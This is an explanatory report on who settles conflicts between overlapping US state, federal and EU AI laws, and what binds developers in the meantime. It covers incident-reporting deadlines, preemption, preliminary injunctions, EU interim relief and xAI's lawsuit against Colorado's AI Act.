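# Who decides when overlapping AI rules conflict, and what happens meanwhile

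## What counts as a conflict between AI rules, and who can settle one

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) normally offer the same model to users across the United States and the European Union, so a single product can fall under many sets of rules. In the United States, most laws written specifically for AI come from state legislatures, and Congress can override them. The European Union has its own AI statute, which covers companies anywhere in the world that sell into its market. Governments have also begun to sign treaties on AI.

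A company can usually obey all the AI rules that apply to it. Occasionally two rules conflict, and someone with authority has to decide which one prevails. The interim period is the time between when a conflict appears and when a binding decision is made on it. The default rule is the one that applies during that period, or that takes over when the decider misses a deadline.

### The AI laws of December 2026

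Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

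New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's governor signed the first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature then rewrote it, and the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026) dates the final amendments to 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Most of its provisions start on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duties to publish a risk plan and hire an outside auditor start a year later.

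Colorado's law instead covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or insurance. The act, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), was signed on 14 May 2026 and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. Its duties also begin on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that start, but the state's draft rules still used that date in late October.

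Of these four statutes, only California's is in effect in early December 2026. The other three take effect on January 1, 2027. States have also passed narrower laws, such as rules on how chatbots may interact with children.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, even though President Trump had warned them against regulating AI.

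The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages, with duties for general-purpose models starting in August 2025. The broadest AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It binds the countries that ratify it, not companies, so it affects developers only through the national laws that carry it out.

### Rules that add up, rules that differ in strictness, and true conflicts

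Most differences between two laws don't affect who must decide, although people often call any difference a conflict. For example, all three frontier laws require a developer to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury, but their deadlines differ.

| State | What starts the clock | Time to report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
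| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |

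Suppose a developer's engineers discover such an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 February 2027, when all three laws apply. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 February. California allows 15 days, until Tuesday, 16 February. The developer can obey all three laws by filing in every state by the Thursday deadline, since California's statute doesn't penalize early reports. The required contents are nearly identical, and each law lets the developer amend the report when it learns more. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

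When the deadlines start is a little less clear than how long they last. If the engineers have good reason to suspect an incident on Monday but confirm it only on Friday, the Illinois deadline has already passed. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which SB 53 doesn't define, so a developer could argue that its 15 days began on Friday. New York's law gives two starting points joined by "or" and doesn't say which one controls. A cautious company would count from Monday in all three states, so the laws still differ only in strictness.

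Other duties add to one another without conflicting. From 2028, Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not. New York requires a statement of who owns the company, renewed every two years, and Illinois requires a similar one every year. Each of the three statutes has a clause making its duties cumulative with those under other laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. That seems right as long as the strictest version of each duty is compatible with all the others.

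Two laws can each be stricter than the other in different respects. California has separate privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compared them with Colorado's act. Colorado's act covers more, because it applies to a tool whose output materially influences a decision about a person, whereas California's rules apply only if the tool substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado also includes insurance and essential government services, and it exempts neither nonprofits nor small companies. But California requires more of the businesses it covers: a fuller notice before use and, with some exceptions, either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer in both states therefore has to meet the stricter requirement on each point, rather than follow only one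 of the laws.

Two rules truly conflict only when a company cannot obey both. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of Colorado's draft rules "diverge unnecessarily" from comparable federal and state frameworks. This may well be a fair complaint about cost, but it doesn't describe a true conflict.

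A true conflict would arise if a state ordered a developer to adjust a hiring model's scores so that the model stopped ranking one group of applicants lower, and a federal regulator then treated the adjusted scores as deceptive because they differed from what the model would otherwise have produced. (The White House put forward a theory like the regulator's in December 2025.) The developer would face a federal penalty for keeping the adjustment and a state penalty for removing it. Reporting sooner or documenting more wouldn't help, because the two rules require opposite things of the same output.

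Even here, whether the conflict can be avoided depends on the regulator's objection. If it objects only that users don't know about the adjustment, the developer could keep the adjustment and disclose it, which would remove the conflict. If it objects to the adjustment itself, someone has to choose between the rules.

### When federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. A federal law can displace a state law in several ways, and this is called preemption.

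Express preemption is the plainest kind of preemption, in which Congress writes a statute that explicitly overrides state law. For example, a 2026 draft bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

In field preemption, Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room, even without such a clause. Courts can then strike down a state law even if it agrees with the federal one. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), when it struck down a state rule on the registration of foreign nationals. The argument looks weak for AI at present because it requires a dense body of federal regulation, which Congress hasn't enacted.

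Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, a company can't comply with both the federal and the state law. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court gave the example of a federal rule that forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state rule that forbids those with less than 8 percent, so that no avocado satisfies both. A grower could avoid the conflict by not selling in that state, but in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a case about drug labels, the Court refused to count leaving the market as a way of complying. In the second situation, a company could obey both laws, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. These cases are harder to predict because judges have to work out what that goal was.

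Federal law can therefore preempt a state rule even when the two don't truly conflict and every company was following the state rule without difficulty. But preemption only lets federal law override state law, so it doesn't resolve conflicts between states. If one state required a disclosure that another prohibited, neither state's law would outrank the other.

How much state law a federal law displaces depends on whether it sets a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. A federal rule giving developers 15 days to report an incident would leave New York's 72-hour deadline in force if it were a floor, but would override that deadline and give developers the full 15 days if it were a ceiling.

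Many federal statutes also contain a savings clause, a provision that lists the state laws they leave in force. The 2026 draft bill would have preserved laws of general applicability and laws about what happens after a model's release. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that a chatbot law governing how companies offer the product would probably survive, but one requiring changes to the model's training might not. A savings clause also doesn't guarantee that a state law will survive. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about airbags, the Supreme Court held that ordinary conflict preemption still applied even though the federal vehicle safety statute had a clause preserving common-law liability.

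### Who has the authority to decide

A legislature can end a conflict by changing the law. Congress can do this for the whole country because it has power over interstate commerce and federal law overrides conflicting state law. A state legislature can do it only by changing its own state's law. New York brought its act closer to California's before the act applied, though it kept its 72-hour reporting deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

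Legislatures can also settle conflicts in advance. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and it overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025. Illinois likewise allows only the state to regulate frontier models.

Courts get their authority from constitutions and from the statutes that define their jurisdiction, but they can't act until someone with a real stake sues. They decide whether federal law preempts a state law. They also apply the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that bars some state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. That makes them the most likely place to bring a conflict between two states' rules.

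An agency has only the power a legislature gives it. A president can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state statute by executive order. The December 2025 order therefore told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, where a judge would decide.

States can also create a decider together through an interstate compact, a binding agreement that can set up a joint body with power to make rules. Some kinds of compact need the consent of Congress. The joint body's authority comes from the member states' adoption of the same text, so it has no authority over a state that doesn't join.

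EU member states have transferred powers to the EU by treaty, and EU law takes precedence over their national law. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Court of Justice has the final word on what the act means. Neither can strike down an American statute. An international tribunal has authority over a conflict between American and EU law only if the countries involved consent, and in most such tribunals a company can't bring a case itself. A developer whose American and European duties conflict may find that nobody has authority over both.

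We can compare conflicts as different as these by asking who decides, by what deadline, which rule applies in the meantime, and how the regulated companies behaved while they waited.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois already include a narrow test for overlapping rules. Each lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard instead, provided the state has designated that standard as substantially equivalent or stricter. The state agency that receives the reports makes the designation, and in Illinois it must consult the attorney general. The California and New York agencies may designate a standard and the Illinois agency must, but no statute sets a deadline for doing so. Until an agency designates a standard, developers in that state must still meet the state's own reporting deadlines.

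The three agencies could easily reach different answers about the same federal text. The draft bill's general deadline was 15 days, the same as California's but five times as long as the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, perhaps because a developer that qualifies there satisfies the whole act and not just the reporting duty. There is little company behavior to observe before 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois reporting duties begin.

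## What binds a company before a court has ruled

In the United States, a state law binds a company from the day it takes effect, even if the company has sued to overturn it. Courts presume that a statute is constitutional until someone shows otherwise. A developer that believes New York's frontier law is invalid must therefore start following it on 1 January 2027, unless a judge blocks it first or the state agrees to delay enforcing it.

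### Suing before being punished

The most direct way for a company to test a law is to break it and then argue in the enforcement case that the law is invalid. If the argument fails, the company incurs the penalty. *Ex parte Young Redux* (2026), a law review article, recounts how Minnesota's legislators relied on this risk when they cut railroad rates in 1907. They expected the railroads to challenge the rates, so they made the penalties severe. Selling a passenger ticket above the legal price was a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and each ticket was a separate offense. The legislators also assigned no particular official to enforce the rates, so that the railroads would have nobody to sue.

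Railroad shareholders still sued the state's attorney general, Edward Young. A federal court ordered Young not to enforce the new freight rates, and when he defied the order, it fined him $100 and placed him in custody. The Supreme Court sided with the shareholders in *Ex parte Young* (1908). It held that penalties are unconstitutional if they are so heavy that nobody dares test the law in court, whether or not the rates were lawful. Young had also claimed sovereign immunity, which generally stops private parties from suing a state without its consent. The Court answered that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law loses the state's protection, so a federal court can order the official to stop.

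Since then, a company facing a real threat of enforcement has usually been able to sue first. It has to sue an official with some connection to enforcing the law. This is easy under California's SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties. It's harder when private people enforce the law. In 2021 Texas let any member of the public sue those who helped with an abortion, for at least $10,000 each time. Challengers ultimately found no official whom a federal court could order to stop enforcing that law. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets injured users sue, so an injunction against the attorney general alone wouldn't protect a chatbot company from their lawsuits.

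### The test for a preliminary injunction

A lawsuit can take years, so a company that doesn't want to comply in the meantime asks for a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). The company must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. A possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. When the opponent is a government, courts largely treat the balance of hardships and the public interest as one question.

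Lost money normally doesn't count as irreparable harm, because the side that loses the case can repay it. But states are generally immune from claims for damages, so many federal courts accept compliance costs as irreparable harm when a company can't recover them. Courts also treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable, which probably helps explain why technology companies often challenge disclosure laws as compelled speech.

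A company can have to obey a law it is challenging in court even if it is likely to win. In June 2025 a federal judge blocked Mississippi from enforcing its age-verification law against several social media companies. An appeals court suspended that injunction a month later, and in August the Supreme Court declined to restore it. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that the companies hadn't shown that the balance of harms favored them.

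The rules that apply can also change several times before a final judgment. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act regulates online services that children are likely to use, and the trade association NetChoice sued before it took effect. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked the whole act in September 2023, and that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted most of that injunction in August 2024. The appeals court left in place the block on a duty to assess and reduce risks to children. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California then blocked the act again on 13 March 2025 in its *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

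A year later the appeals court partly reversed that order too. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reported on 12 March that the judges had found NetChoice hadn't shown it was likely to defeat the requirement to estimate users' ages. Four rulings in 30 months had each changed what a company had to do, and the case was still going.

### Why an injunction can protect one developer and not its rival

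Until 2025, federal judges sometimes issued universal injunctions, which stopped a government from enforcing a rule against anyone. The Supreme Court largely ended this practice in a case about President Trump's order on birthright citizenship. According to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc*, the Court held by 6 votes to 3 on 27 June 2025 that such injunctions likely exceed the authority Congress has given federal courts. Justice Barrett based the majority opinion on history. SCOTUSblog explained that courts in early England and America had offered no similar remedy and that universal injunctions remained rare until about 2000.

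The case concerned a federal order, but its reasoning is about the powers of federal courts, so it also applies to challenges to state laws. If one frontier developer wins an injunction against Illinois's audit requirement, Illinois can still enforce it against the developer's competitors, who would have to pay for an audit at least until they won injunctions of their own.

In a similar earlier case in Mississippi, the June 2025 injunction covered only eight companies while it lasted, including Meta and YouTube, as MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others* reported. The state could still act against TikTok, which didn't belong to NetChoice, the group that had brought the case. TikTok could have cited the ruling in its own defense, but other trial judges didn't have to follow it. An appeals court ruling against a law gives companies outside the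 case more protection because it binds every federal trial court in the appeals court's region.

Companies can widen the protection by suing through a trade association or asking the court to treat them as a class. When a federal court blocked a Texas food-labeling law in February 2026, the injunction covered the associations that had sued and all their members, according to FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Preliminarily Enjoins Texas Labeling Law* (2026). A court may also still issue a broader order where the plaintiff needs one to get complete relief, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. That exception probably won't help a developer's rivals much, because a state can leave one developer alone while enforcing the law against everyone else. Companies could also sue in state court, since *CASA* doesn't limit state courts' powers.

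### Whether a state can punish conduct that took place under an injunction

The Supreme Court has not settled whether a state can seek penalties from a developer that ignored a law while a judge had blocked it, if a higher court later decides that the law was valid all along.

The Court came close to deciding this in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). MITE wanted to buy an Illinois company, Chicago Rivet & Machine. Illinois required bidders to register takeover offers with the state and give 20 days' notice, during which they couldn't put the offer to shareholders. On 19 January 1979 MITE filed its offer with the federal securities regulator and sued Illinois, arguing that the state law was invalid. On 1 February the Illinois secretary of state gave notice of a planned order to stop the bid. The trial court issued a preliminary injunction against the state the next day, and on 5 February MITE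 published its offer without registering it. MITE later gave up the bid, but the state still intended to seek civil and criminal penalties if it won on appeal.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law, so MITE owed nothing. The majority said the effect of the injunction was not a frivolous question but left it for a future enforcement case. Justices Stevens and Marshall each thought the Court had to answer it first, because if the injunction had permanently protected MITE, there was no live dispute to decide.

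Stevens believed federal judges have no power to excuse anyone from a valid state law. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction on a mere probability of success, and the winner usually has to post a bond in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. Stevens thought permanent immunity was a poor fit with both features. The order in MITE's case also restrained only the secretary of state, although other people could enforce the act. He accepted that Illinois courts might choose to treat the injunction as a defense, but no federal rule would require them to.

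Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, thought that federal judges can grant either temporary or permanent protection from penalties, and that courts should presume the protection is permanent unless the judge states otherwise in the order. A company gains little from an injunction if the state can punish it afterwards, and MITE had told the regulator in writing that it wouldn't begin its offer without one. Marshall also thought permanent protection would do little harm to the state, which could still punish the same company for conduct before or after the injunction, and everyone else for conduct at any time. His rule covered only penalties, so if MITE had completed the purchase and the law had turned out to be valid, Illinois could still have undone the deal. By analogy, a state that couldn't fine an AI developer for releasing a model while protected by an injunction might still be able to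 order changes to the model.

Nobody joined Stevens on this point. Justice Powell agreed with Marshall that there was no live dispute, but gave no reasons. That makes at most three votes for permanent protection, too few to settle the law.

An older case, *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), supports Marshall and arguably goes further. A laundry company had raised its prices above a limit set by a state commission. It could get a court to review the limit only by breaking it and risking a penalty of $500 a day. The U.S. Supreme Court held these penalties unconstitutional, as it had in *Ex parte Young*, and sent the case back for a ruling on the price limit itself. Justice Brandeis wrote for the Court that even if the limit proved lawful, the trial court should permanently bar any penalties that had built up during the lawsuit, provided the company had reasonable grounds to contest the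 limit. The trial court had refused a preliminary injunction, so Brandeis's wording seems to protect the company even for days when no injunction was in force.

*Love* may not help most AI developers, though. The system in that case offered no safe way to get a hearing, while a developer today can normally sue before it breaks the law. The opinion also doesn't explain where a federal court gets the power to cancel penalties under a valid state law, which was Stevens's objection.

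A hypothetical example shows how much the answer matters. A state AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a developer doesn't comply. The developer sues on 4 January and wins a preliminary injunction on 1 March. On 1 February 2028 a higher court upholds the law, lifts the injunction and ends the case. The developer needs two weeks to comply and does so from 15 February.

| Period | Days | Stevens | Marshall | *Love*, read broadly |
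|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 January 2027, before the lawsuit | 3 | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| 4 January–28 February 2027, lawsuit but no injunction | 56 | Liable | Liable | Protected |
| 1 March 2027–31 January 2028, injunction in force | 337 | Liable | Protected | Protected |
| 1–14 February 2028, after the case ends | 14 | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Total days of possible liability | 410 | 410 | 73 | 17 |

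The *Love* column assumes the developer had reasonable grounds for its challenge. A rival that broke the law on the same dates but did not join the lawsuit could be liable for all 410 days under any of the three views.

The question attracted new attention after Mitchell (2018) argued in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* that courts cannot erase a statute and can only decline to apply it and order officials not to enforce it. According to Yeomans (2023), in *The Enduring Protection of Prospective Relief*, Mitchell thought this meant that once an injunction ends, the state can punish people who broke the law while the injunction was in force, and that officials can make people obey a blocked law by threatening to punish them later. Texas put a version of this idea into its 2021 abortion law, which bars defendants from relying on a court decision that a later court overrules. Oklahoma copied the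 wording.

Yeomans rejects Mitchell's conclusion. Federal courts can hear a dispute only if a ruling would remedy the plaintiff's injury. For decades they have heard cases from people whose injury was that fear of punishment kept them from doing something the Constitution may protect. If the state could later punish them for what they did while an injunction was in force, the injunction wouldn't remove that fear, and the courts would have had no basis for hearing those cases. This is a good argument, but protection from later punishment isn't the only benefit an injunction can offer. MITE's order also stopped Illinois from blocking the bid while it was under way, which was valuable in itself.

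Other arguments appeal to fairness. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the Constitution would prevent states from punishing abortions that took place before the ruling. Federal appeals courts likewise refused to make public-sector unions repay fees they had collected under a Supreme Court precedent that the Court later overruled. But in both situations, people had relied on the Supreme Court itself. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Court gave much less weight to a defendant's reliance on an appeals court's reading of a criminal statute, and a preliminary injunction from a single trial judge is an even weaker basis for reliance.

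The Court has since described preliminary injunctions in a way that is more consistent with Stevens's view. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), it held that plaintiffs who win only a preliminary injunction can't recover their lawyers' fees under a federal civil rights statute. According to JD Supra, the Court reasoned that such injunctions don't provide "enduring judicial relief on the merits." But the case was about fees, and the Court didn't resolve the question of later penalties.

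A developer can reduce the risk by asking the judge to state in the injunction that it permanently bars penalties for the period it covers. Marshall would have enforced such a clause, but Stevens would have said the judge had no power to add it. A promise from the state avoids the question of the judge's power. In *Harrison v. NAACP* (1959), Virginia's officials assured the Supreme Court that they would never prosecute the plaintiffs for what they did during the litigation, and the Court held them to it.

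### Which rule applies during a lawsuit in the European Union

In the EU, the answer depends on whether the challenged rule is national or European. If a national law conflicts with EU law, a national court can suspend it straight away. In the leading case, *Factortame* (1990), Spanish-controlled fishing companies challenged a British statute that barred their boats from fishing as British vessels. English law didn't allow interim injunctions against the government. The Court of Justice held that a national court must ignore such a restriction if that restriction alone prevents it from protecting rights under EU law. A developer could use the same principle against a national AI law that conflicts with the EU AI Act.

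A challenge to the AI Act itself would be much harder. In *Foto-Frost* (1987), the Court of Justice held that national courts can uphold an EU act but only the EU's own courts can declare one invalid. A national judge who doubts an act's validity has to send the question to the Court of Justice, a procedure known as a preliminary reference. By contrast, any American federal trial judge can refuse to apply an act of Congress they find unconstitutional.

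References took an average of about 17 months in both 2023 and 2024, according to the Court's statistics, whereas MITE got its injunction in 14 days. The national case has to wait for the Court's answer.

The EU act normally remains in force during those months. *Zuckerfabrik* (1991), in which sugar producers challenged a levy, created a narrow exception. A national court may suspend a national measure that applies an EU act, such as a demand for payment, if it has serious doubts about whether the act is valid. It must also refer the question to the Court of Justice, unless that court is already considering it. The company must be at risk of serious and irreparable damage before the Court of Justice rules, and purely financial loss generally doesn't qualify. The national court must give weight to the EU's interest in having its law applied, and if a suspension would put EU money at risk,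 it must be able to demand a guarantee from the company, much as an American court can demand a bond.

Developers of general-purpose models will often be unable to use this exception, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act against them directly and there is no national measure to suspend. They have to challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, normally within about two months. The challenge doesn't suspend the decision, but the court's president can suspend it in urgent cases. Amazon won a suspension order in September 2023, which let it delay publishing a database of its advertisements that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required. The Court of Justice overturned the order in March 2024, and Amazon had to comply while its main case continued.

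## Colorado's AI Act, rewritten before any court ruled

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in the United States, then postponed it. An AI company and the federal government asked a court to strike the law down, and the legislature then replaced it before it applied. No judge has ruled on whether either version is valid, so the legislature has made every change to the law so far.

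### What the 2024 law required

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and the law's definition covered both unequal treatment and unequal results. The law exempted systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and that exemption was later challenged in court.

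In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, set out the duties it would face. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. They had to tell the public and the businesses that used their systems, known as deployers, how they assessed and reduced those risks. If a developer received a credible report that its system had discriminated, it had to inform the state's attorney general. Deployers had to run risk-management programs and carry out impact assessments.

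The penalty could reach $20,000 per violation. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so injured consumers couldn't sue under it.

The Act covered AI used in areas such as hiring and lending. xAI argued that Grok, its general-purpose chatbot, counted as high-risk because recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. On that reading, a developer's duties depended partly on how its customers used the model.

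The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Polis called legislators back for a special session, partly to fix the law, but they agreed only to delay it until 30 June 2026.

### The lawsuit and the Justice Department

On 9 April 2026, 82 days before the new start date, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. It made four kinds of constitutional claim.

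xAI's main argument was about free speech. The company said the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change what Grok tells users about contested subjects, and the disclosure duties would force the company itself to speak about those subjects. It also claimed the state favored one viewpoint, because the law prohibited some kinds of differential treatment and exempted others.

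xAI challenged the law's geographic reach under the Commerce Clause. The company is incorporated in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no Colorado office. The law would still apply whenever a decision affected a Colorado resident, even if the developer and the deployer were both elsewhere. xAI also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce far outweighed any local benefit.

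xAI argued that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" were too vague for a company to know what the law required. The attorney general could write rules defining them, which xAI said invited arbitrary enforcement. xAI also argued that the diversity exemption violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits when a state may treat people differently by race or sex.

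None of these was a preemption claim. xAI was arguing that the state had no power to pass this law, whatever Congress did.

The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, this was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules, and Colorado's was the only state law President Trump's December 2025 executive order had singled out.

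The department relied on equal protection alone. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, identify two arguments in the complaint. The first is that the law compelled discrimination, because companies that could be liable for unequal results would adjust their systems by race or sex to even them out. The second is that the diversity exemption permitted intentional discrimination.

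The department probably left out xAI's other claims because of how it joined the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join an equal protection lawsuit if the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The judge's order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, relied on that right. Weiser didn't oppose the request, and the judge granted it the same day.

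The department's first argument comes close to describing a true conflict. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from adjusting hiring test scores by race or sex, so an employer that did this to comply with Colorado's act could have broken federal law. But SB 24-205 required reasonable care without ordering anyone to adjust scores. A developer might have met that duty by removing an irrelevant input that put one group at a disadvantage, or by warning deployers about a known weakness. No court has considered whether such steps would have been enough.

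### A pause that depends on Colorado's own rulemaking

On the day the Justice Department joined, all three parties asked the court to pause the case. According to their motion, quoted in StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026), Weiser didn't intend to write any rules until the legislative session ended, because legislators might replace the law. He also didn't intend to enforce the law or any replacement until the rules were finished.

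Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed to the pause on 27 April in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). The order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had not yet made that request, and the order gives it until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to do so. The same terms apply to any law passed in the same session to replace or amend SB 24-205.

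The pause therefore can't run out until Colorado adopts its rules, xAI files its motion, the court rules on the motion and another 14 days pass. The state controls the first step. The court has no deadline for its ruling, so the table below assumes it rules 60 days after the motion is due. The table also assumes the replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Colorado adopts final rules | xAI's motion is due | Court rules | Last day of protected conduct | Days the law is in effect without penalties |
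|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 12 January 2027 | 13 March 2027 | 27 March 2027 | 86 |
| 31 December 2026 | 28 January 2027 | 29 March 2027 | 12 April 2027 | 102 |
| 31 March 2027 | 28 April 2027 | 27 June 2027 | 11 July 2027 | 192 |

Each day the state takes to finish its rules extends the pause by a day. The replacement law requires the attorney general to adopt them before 1 January 2027, but missing that deadline would prolong the companies' protection.

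The order ties the 28-day deadline for xAI's motion only to the adoption of rules, whether they carry out the old law or its replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) instead describes the 28 days as starting when the state finishes its rules or when legislators pass a replacement law. On that reading, the motion would have been due by about 11 June, but xAI filed nothing in June and the court took no action over it.

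Chung found good cause for the pause because it would save the parties the cost of litigating and would not harm anyone outside the case. He didn't decide whether xAI was likely to win, or apply the rest of the usual test for a preliminary injunction. None of the parties had a reason to dispute his finding, but Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told StateScoop that delay could harm people in Colorado by leaving discriminatory uses of AI unchecked. Existing civil rights law still applied to those uses, but the new duties to look for problems in advance did not.

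The order also largely avoids the question that the Supreme Court left open in *Edgar v. MITE*, whether a state can later punish what a company did while an injunction protected it. Under Chung's order, Colorado can't penalize violations from before the cutoff, even if xAI loses its motion. Weiser agreed to this, much as Virginia's officials promised not to prosecute in *Harrison v. NAACP*. Some risk remains because a court can modify such an order, and the text doesn't cover what happens if xAI drops the case before any ruling.

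It's less clear which companies the order protects. Cooper and colleagues describe an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order refers to "alleged violations" without specifying whose, so read literally it stops enforcement against everyone. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision against universal injunctions may not prevent this, because Weiser consented to the order. If the state investigated a rival of xAI, the rival could cite the order's wording, but it isn't a party to the case, and a judge might read the order more narrowly.

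### What the replacement law kept and dropped

On 28 April, with two weeks of the session left, Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had yet introduced a bill to revise SB 24-205. Legislators then passed Senate Bill 26-189 by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). They adjourned on 13 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. The court's order requires the bill to have been "enacted during" the session. Read very literally, that could exclude a bill signed after adjournment, but nobody has raised this in the case.

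The new law covers many of the same kinds of decisions but requires much less of companies. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, legislators removed developers' and deployers' duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers no longer need a risk-management program or impact assessments, and companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general. EPIC called many of the removed requirements important protections.

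The law still requires deployers to tell people when they use an automated system in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. That person can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, ask for a human review. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the right to correct doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. A rejected job applicant could correct a wrong employment date but couldn't demand a different score.

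Developers must give deployers technical documentation covering a system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of its training data, as far as the developers know them. They don't have to reveal source code or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The attorney general remains the only enforcer.

These changes remove much of what xAI and the Justice Department challenged. EPIC noted that they might make some or all of the claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on those claims. The equal protection claims look weakest now, since they depended on the discrimination duty and its diversity exemption. That matters most for the Justice Department, which made no other claim.

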